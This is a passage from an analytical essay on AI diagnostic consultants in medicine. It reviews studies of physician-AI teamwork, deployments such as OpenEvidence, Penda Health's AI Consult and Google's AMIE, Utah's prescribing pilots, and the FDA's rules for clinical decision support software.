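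By the same calculation, if the physician would score 90 alone and the AI only 70, the pair would score about 90 without citations and 78 with them. Whether trust in the AI helps or harms depends on which of the two is the better diagnostician. Everett and colleagues' result for seeing the AI's opinion first may therefore be due less to the order than to the six cases, on which the AI happened to be very good.

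Physicians can also give advice too little weight. In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. By one measure, an AI did better than 78 per cent of them, yet its assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they discounted its advice. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI handle the cases where it is confident and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Physicians would then steer the diagnosis only in the cases left to them.

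### The reply

Defenders of the physician's role have two main answers. Fairly good evidence supports the first, that the participants did not know how to use the tool. GPT-4's lead over the physicians using it shrank from 16 points to between 2 and 8 when Everett and colleagues gave more experienced users a program designed for the purpose.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 physicians who had been trained to use AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a talk, reports an improvement of 27.5 percentage points and credits the training. But since all 60 physicians had the training, the trial can show that AI helped trained physicians but not how much the training contributed. Trained physicians in the automation-bias trial still did worse when they received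 flawed advice.

The reasons for the original gap remain uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that Goh and colleagues did not test their explanations. Physicians may have given the AI poor instructions, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. More practice would improve the instructions, but it might not make physicians more willing to reconsider, since the residents who used QMR also clung to their first diagnoses after hours of training.

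The format of the advice matters too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses, the kind of advice QMR had offered, clearly improved on no advice.

Written cases also arrive after a clinician has done much of the work, as they did in the 1982 test of INTERNIST-1, so that clinician deserves part of the credit for the "AI alone" score. McDuff and colleagues call CPCs "diagnostic puzzles" and are very cautious about using AMIE without a physician. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases came with the information already gathered.

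Microsoft's study weakens this objection, because MAI-DxO had to choose its own questions and tests. But it did not have to get a frightened patient to talk, notice a rash or decide whether a liver felt enlarged. The gatekeeper supplied this information on request, as a physician did for INTERNIST-1. The result is therefore better evidence for a Greek Oracle with a competent clinician at the bedside than for an AI without one.

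A test on ordinary hospital charts also weakens the objection somewhat. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of emergency patients at several stages, from first assessment to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). M3 Global Research reports that there were 76 patients and that the model was o1-preview. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or close to correct in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. Nobody had edited these records for publication, so the AI's advantage does not depend on a polished account. However, nurses and doctors had still written the records, and the physicians had to work from a chart without seeing the patient, which took away the advantage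 that Miller thought most important.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* rejects contests between AI and physicians, arguing that they encourage a misleading story about replacement and that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. This is close to Miller's standard and has the same weakness of not measuring what the AI can do alone. Hospitals need to compare physicians with and without a tool to decide whether to buy it, but they also need to know what the tool can do alone to decide how physicians should use it.

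### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

No experiment described so far varies both who gathers the information and who makes the diagnosis. One that did would need ordinary patients, including many with nothing seriously wrong, and physicians with good training in the tool. Researchers could assign the patients at random to one of three kinds of consultation:

- The physician examines the patient and makes the diagnosis without AI.
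- The physician examines the patient, asks the AI whatever seems useful and makes the diagnosis.
- The AI chooses the questions, examinations and tests, the physician carries them out, and the AI makes the diagnosis.

The last of these is the Greek Oracle model. For safety, a physician would have to review the AI's diagnosis before anyone acted on it, but the researchers could record the diagnosis before that review. They would then follow the patients long enough to learn what each one had, and count unnecessary tests and missed emergencies as well as correct diagnoses.

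If the AI-led consultations produced better diagnoses than those in which trained physicians used the AI as they liked, this would suggest that the physicians' steering made diagnoses less accurate, since poor training or tidy written cases could not explain the difference. If the physicians who steered did better, the AI's lead in the earlier experiments would probably have come from the way researchers prepared the cases. The researchers could also give the AI the physicians' notes from the consultations they steered. If the AI diagnosed better from those notes than from its own questioning, the result would show that physicians contribute more by gathering information from patients than by interpreting it.

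Simulated consultations would be easier to start with. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a voice-based assistant that advises physicians during a consultation, to measure its benefits and physicians' overreliance on it. Adding consultations that the AI directs would let researchers compare directing with advising, without risk to patients.

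Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently, according to EconoTimes. The study would test whether the AI can gather information from real people. But as Microsoft has described it, the physicians would work separately from the AI, so the study would not show how the diagnosis changes when a physician directs the AI.

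## AI consultants in clinics and in regulation

Clinicians and patients were already using AI consultants while researchers were still testing how well physicians work with them. The systems differ in who directs the consultation. With some, the physician asks every question. Others check the physician's work and interrupt. A few question the patient directly and leave a physician to review the outcome.

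### The physician asks

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' medical questions in ordinary language and gives references. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 *JAMA* study of 270 million questions that 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners asked the service. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, far more than QMR ever had.

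OpenEvidence claims that more than 40 per cent of US physicians use its service on an average day. It counted about 18 million consultations in December 2025, up from about 3 million monthly a year earlier.

Most clinicians seem to use it for reference. Only 13.9 per cent of the questions were about diagnosis, a smaller share than in the Oregon clinic's literature searches. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the same study, adds that 33.1 per cent were about treatment. The physician decides whether to ask, how to word the question and what to do with the answer, much as with QMR's electronic textbook.

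Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 per cent of questions were outside the physician's own field. Physicians evidently turn to the service when they know they need help, but they are also least able to spot a wrong answer to those questions. The study did not measure how often the answers were right or what happened to the patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the company.

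### The AI watches and interrupts

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has built a system called AI Consult that is close to the "watchdog" van Ginneken proposed in 1999. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult developed. The first version, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits, and often did not act on correct advice.

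In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs by itself. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines. The clinician then sees one of three signals:

- a green tick if the model has found no problem;
- a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore;
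- a red pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Even after a red warning, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged. Penda at first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the system to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

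Korom and colleagues report that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, or about 5.5 per 100, and that this was a reduction of 16 per cent. The rate without it must therefore have been about 5.5 ÷ 0.16, or 35 per 100. The same calculation gives approximate rates for the other kinds of error:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
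| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These are useful improvements, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. The rates are uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, since the raters did not know which group a visit belonged to. But they saw only the records, so the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better notes more than better care.

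The study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients had no follow-up data. Since most of the others improved in both groups, telephone follow-up was unlikely to reveal much difference. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

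At first, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as the system would have recorded for colleagues who never saw the warnings. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, and managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 16 per cent in this later period, compared with a statistically uncertain 6 per cent in the first month. The larger reduction therefore reflects both the software and the managers' efforts.

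Officially, the clinician makes every decision. But a clinician whose employer tracks unresolved warnings has a reason to follow them even when they seem wrong. When the last check of a diagnosis was red, the raters found a diagnostic error in 46 per cent of visits, compared with 21 per cent when it was green. The colours are therefore informative, but more than half of the red visits had no diagnostic error that the raters could see. For the choice of tests, the colour was unrelated to the raters' judgment.

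### The AI takes the history and a physician reviews

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes Google's test of its diagnostic language model, AMIE, which had to interview patients without giving them individual medical advice. AMIE then prepared possible diagnoses, a plan, a clinical note and a message to the patient for a physician to review.

The study used 60 simulated cases. One group of primary care physicians and another of nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same rules as AMIE. AMIE scored 64 per cent for eliciting warning signs of serious illness, while the two groups of clinicians scored 40 and 52 per cent. Its notes and messages also received higher ratings after review. But the clinicians had to hold back advice they would normally give, so the comparison does not show how well they would do in an ordinary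 consultation.

This arrangement reverses the roles in an INTERNIST-1 consultation, since the AI gathers the findings and the physician makes the final decision. The reviewing physician has only the answers to questions that AMIE chose. If Miller was right that physicians choose their questions according to what they suspect, the AI has done part of the diagnosis before the physician sees the case.

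Utah went further in October 2026, when it approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health diagnoses acne in real patients and prescribes for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

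The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out the limits. The AI can prescribe only low-risk medicines that patients apply to the skin. It must turn away, or refer to a physician, anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Physicians' supervision loosens in three stages:

- Two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
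- After hundreds of cases, if the physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and it has missed no patient it should have excluded, the company can apply to have physicians review the prescriptions weekly, after the fact.
- In the long term, reviewers audit at least 10 per cent of the prescriptions each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

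In the first stage, the AI proposes and physicians decide. In the last stage, as many as nine in ten prescriptions could reach patients without a physician reviewing them. This is the Greek Oracle model, except that the patient supplies the data instead of a physician.

The conditions for loosening supervision are sensible but weaker than they look. The AI and the physicians can agree and both be wrong, and if the reviewers see the AI's choice before making their own, automation bias could raise the agreement rate. A record with no missed exclusions may also rest on few patients. If 30 of the first 300 patients ought to be turned away, an AI that misses one such patient in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of catching all 30.

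Choosing acne limits the damage from such mistakes. The office says it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

Utah also has pilots in which an AI only renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. In the pilot for the company Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. These thresholds are stricter than Nolla's, although renewing a prescription is simpler than diagnosing a disease. Physicians may disagree with each other more about a first treatment than about a renewal, which would make 99 per cent agreement unattainable for any program.

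In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend one of its renewal pilots, run by the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. That review addressed the concern about patients at the time, but the response did not settle whether the review should later be relaxed.

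### The US exemption for decision support

Software that helps to diagnose disease can count as a medical device under US law, and its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation, which is not legally binding. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

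- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

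FDA interprets the third criterion to mean that software may offer options but not a specific answer or instruction. A ranked list of possible diagnoses meets the criterion, while a single diagnosis does not. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

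This policy was new in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, relaxed a position that FDA had defended only a year earlier. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency had not changed its reading of the law and had left "clinically appropriate" undefined. Covington was commenting on the version of 6 January. Its replacement includes an example of software that may name one disease "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable" but gives no figure, whereas INTERNIST-1's 90-point rule was an attempt to make the same idea exact.

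FDA's examples show where it draws the line for software that gives a single recommendation:

| Purpose | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or signals |
| Risk of heart disease | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
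| Radiology reports | Summarises the radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Back pain | Recommends care for chronic pain | Recommends care for acute pain after an injury |

Urgency matters because a professional who must act at once has no time to check the advice. FDA cites automation bias as a reason urgency matters. It also counts software as a device if it gives recommendations directly to patients, which seems to include Nolla's software. Utah says its agreements do not change FDA's authority, and it makes each company responsible for any federal permission it needs.

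None of the four criteria concerns who directs the consultation. A program could choose every question, as INTERNIST-1 did, and still qualify if it ended with a ranked list and gave the physician enough information to check it. INTERNIST-1 would probably have failed the fourth criterion because it did not explain its conclusions. QMR would have had a stronger case because its users could look up the findings and scores behind each disease. The legal distinction is therefore close to the one between a tool and an oracle, but it depends on whether the physician can check the answer rather than on who directs the consultation.

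The fourth criterion is weak because a physician who can check an answer may not do so. FDA recommends that developers describe their methods, data and test results in plain language, and point out anything missing from the patient's information. This helps physicians who read it, but in the experiment on false reliance, physicians were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation. Software could therefore meet the criterion and still mislead them. FDA suggests that some developers test whether users can review the basis of the advice, but it does not require all developers to do so.

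The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, a category that includes language models, and published a discussion paper in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business group's response, describes a proposal to rank devices by how independently they act and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The first criterion is close to the question of whether the physician or the program directs the diagnosis. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

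### The obstacles of the 1980s

Data entry is now much easier because a language model accepts the clinician's own words. AI Consult requires no extra typing because it reads the record as the clinician writes it. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that OpenEvidence began offering hospitals a free connection to their electronic records in December 2026. This connection could bring the same benefit to physicians who ask OpenEvidence questions.

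But a record contains only what somebody has written, as van Ginneken warned. Some of Penda's clinicians were used to finishing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so warnings came too late. Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

Language models have also removed most of the waiting. AI Consult responds in under three seconds on average. Speed still affected its design. In the first weeks, slow responses arrived after clinicians had moved on, and Penda preferred a fast model to one that reasoned longer. Physicians now need time mainly to check the advice. Nolla's first stage requires two physicians for each prescription, while an ordinary appointment needs one.

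Lack of access to AI consultants is the obstacle that has most clearly disappeared. Hundreds of thousands of American clinicians now use OpenEvidence every month, and most of Penda's clinics are in low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi.

INTERNIST-1's developers could judge its coverage by listing the diseases in its knowledge base and counting the missing ones. Nobody can do that for a language model, which has some information about almost every disease but may be unreliable on any of them. Physicians who ask about an unfamiliar disease still cannot tell how far to trust the answer, so Van Ginneken's paradox persists. Physicians also ask more about treatment than diagnosis, while most published tests have dealt with diagnosis and examination questions.

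The model's general knowledge did not cover local conditions, so Penda had to give it Kenyan guidelines and stop it from recommending tests that the clinics could not perform.

Utah avoids much of the paradox by restricting Nolla's AI to one disease and specifying which patients it must refuse. But the AI still has to recognise when a rash only looks like acne, and there is no comparable way to set the limits in advance for general diagnosis.

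Language models also appear to meet the demand for explanations. AI Consult gives a reason and a suggested action with each warning, and OpenEvidence supplies references. A physician can ask a chatbot to justify its answer or explain what would change it.

### Problems the developers did not have

A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The model generates the explanation by producing likely text, which doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the answer. INTERNIST-1, by contrast, gave no reasons, but anyone with its knowledge base could recalculate a score and see exactly which findings had produced it.

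An explanation can still be useful if it is a good argument, regardless of how the model reached its answer. When an AI advises against an antibiotic and cites a guideline, the physician can read the guideline and decide whether it applies. But a physician may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. The *JAMA* editorial published with the OpenEvidence study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the AI has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

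The same editorial raised a question about learning, since physicians early in their careers are among the heaviest users of OpenEvidence. Ready-made summaries could help them learn, or could spare them the effort they need to learn to reason. In the Penda study, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with AI Consult but did not fall among the others, so those with AI Consult seem to have begun avoiding mistakes before it warned them. They may also have learned which details to write down to avoid a warning. The study did not test how they performed without the system after using it.

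Developers can also replace the model behind a consultant at any time. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch to any language model, which makes improvements easy to adopt. But the 2025 error rates are for GPT-4o with Penda's instructions, and a new model could make different mistakes. Myers's successors, by contrast, could inspect each change to QMR's knowledge base. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to monitor devices after they go on sale, when developers would make such replacements.

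Responsibility for mistakes is less clear when the physician does not direct the system. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers have asked FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI's outputs. Every prescription is still issued under a physician's licence, although by the last stage of the pilot that physician may never have seen it.
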